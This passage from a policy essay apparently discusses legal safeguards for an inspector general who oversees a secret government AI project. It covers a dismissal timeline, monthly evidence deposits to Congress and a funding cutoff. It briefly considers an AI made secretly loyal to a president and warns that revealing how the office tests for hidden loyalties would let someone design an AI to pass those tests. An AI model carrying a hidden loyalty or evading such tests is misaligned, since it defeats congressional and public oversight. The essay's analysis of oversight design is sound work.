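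| Monday | The ally arrives and asks for all drafts; staff must decide whose orders to follow | The deputy continues the inquiry and asks a judge to protect the files |
| End of week 1 | Members of Congress write letters asking for reasons | The judge has held a hearing on the files and the deputy's access |
| Week 2 | The ally can close the inquiry or let it stall | If the ally has kept the deputy out, the project may not start new training after June 18 |
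| Week 3 | Ellis asks for emergency reinstatement, as the IGs did in 2025, and probably loses | The committees can question the DNI about the finding |
| Week 5 | If the president sent notice on June 4, the ally may now be able to serve lawfully | The deputy still runs the office; the president can nominate a new ICIG |
| Month 8 | A judge may rule that the dismissal was unlawful but refuse to reinstate Ellis | The Senate may be considering a nominee, knowing what Ellis found |

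If the president nominates nobody, the first deadline under current law would not come until December 31, 2027, when the 210 days allowed for a nomination end. The president would then have 30 more days to tell Congress why there was no nominee, under the rule reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Presidential Explanation of Failure to Nominate an Inspector General*.

The deputy would have a good argument even under current law. If the dismissal was void, Ellis still held the post and was in effect on leave, so the deputy should be in charge and the president could not bring in an outsider. But a court could take months to agree, and by then the ally could have read every file.

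The test makes the combined design look better than it is in one respect, because the president acted three days after a deposit. A dismissal on June 30 would have left almost a month of work undeposited. An IG who expected trouble could make extra deposits, so the law should allow them. The design would also do nothing about a hidden loyalty that Ellis had never found. And if the project's managers ignored the law and locked out the deputy and GAO's team that night, the committees would have only the June 1 deposit, though they would at least know what to ask about.

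### Objections

Presidents would object that the deposits take away their control over secrets, because monthly deliveries leave no room for the usual negotiation with Congress. Congress could let the DNI hold back specific items for up to seven days, as long as senior committee members immediately got a list of those items. That would not settle the hardest case, in which someone has made the AI secretly loyal to the president. The president's orders to the AI would then be the most important evidence, and also the records a court would be most likely to let the president withhold.

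More copies also increase the chance of a leak. The deposits would contain findings and evidence but not the AI itself, and committee staff could keep them on paper in a secure room. The IG should leave out details of how the office tests for hidden loyalties, since anyone who learned them could design an AI to pass the tests. The small remaining risk seems worth accepting, because without the deposits a single email could hide a serious finding from everyone outside the project.

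IGs can also be wrong, abusive or partisan, so someone has to be able to remove them. This is a good argument against a board that needs four votes, but a weaker one against the combined design, because that design leaves the president free to dismiss the IG. The funding clause does not require the IG's approval for anything, so an IG could not stop the project by withholding it.

Someone outside the IG's office should still investigate complaints about the IG. Allison Lerner, a former chair of the IGs' council, suggested moving that job from the council to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblower cases. Greenblatt agreed that the council should stop doing it but warned that a partisan could lead the Office of Special Counsel.

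A funding cutoff could be dangerous if a rival country were close to building AGI. Two weeks' warning and the exceptions for security and safety would reduce the danger, and the president could end the cutoff at any time by letting the deputy work. A greater worry is that a president might ignore the cutoff and pay for the training from a secret account. GAO's team could probably tell from the computing logs that a large training run had begun, but Congress would then have to act.

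The most serious objection is that Congress may not act. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0* argues that the legal limits on removal have given IGs "no protection in practice", and that their independence has often depended on Congress defending it. Goldsmith likewise concluded that legal devices could not save IGs from an aggressive president unless Congress pushed back politically, and he was not hopeful. The day after the 2025 dismissals, Senator Chuck Grassley said there might be good reason for them, and Senator Rand Paul said many of the IGs needed replacing.

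*Congress's Anti-Removal Power in Action*, in the Yale Journal on Regulation, points out that Congress has other tools for protecting officials if its members will face the political consequences of using them. Many members of a president's own party will not, so the combined design relies little on them after a dismissal. No vote is needed for the deputy to take over or for the money to stop, and one senior member from either party can open the deposit.

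Congress would still have to pass the law. It will have the most leverage when a president asks for money to build the project, because it can attach these clauses to the funding. But existing policy lets an agency start a secret AI project with money it already has, so if Congress waits for the request, the project may already be running.
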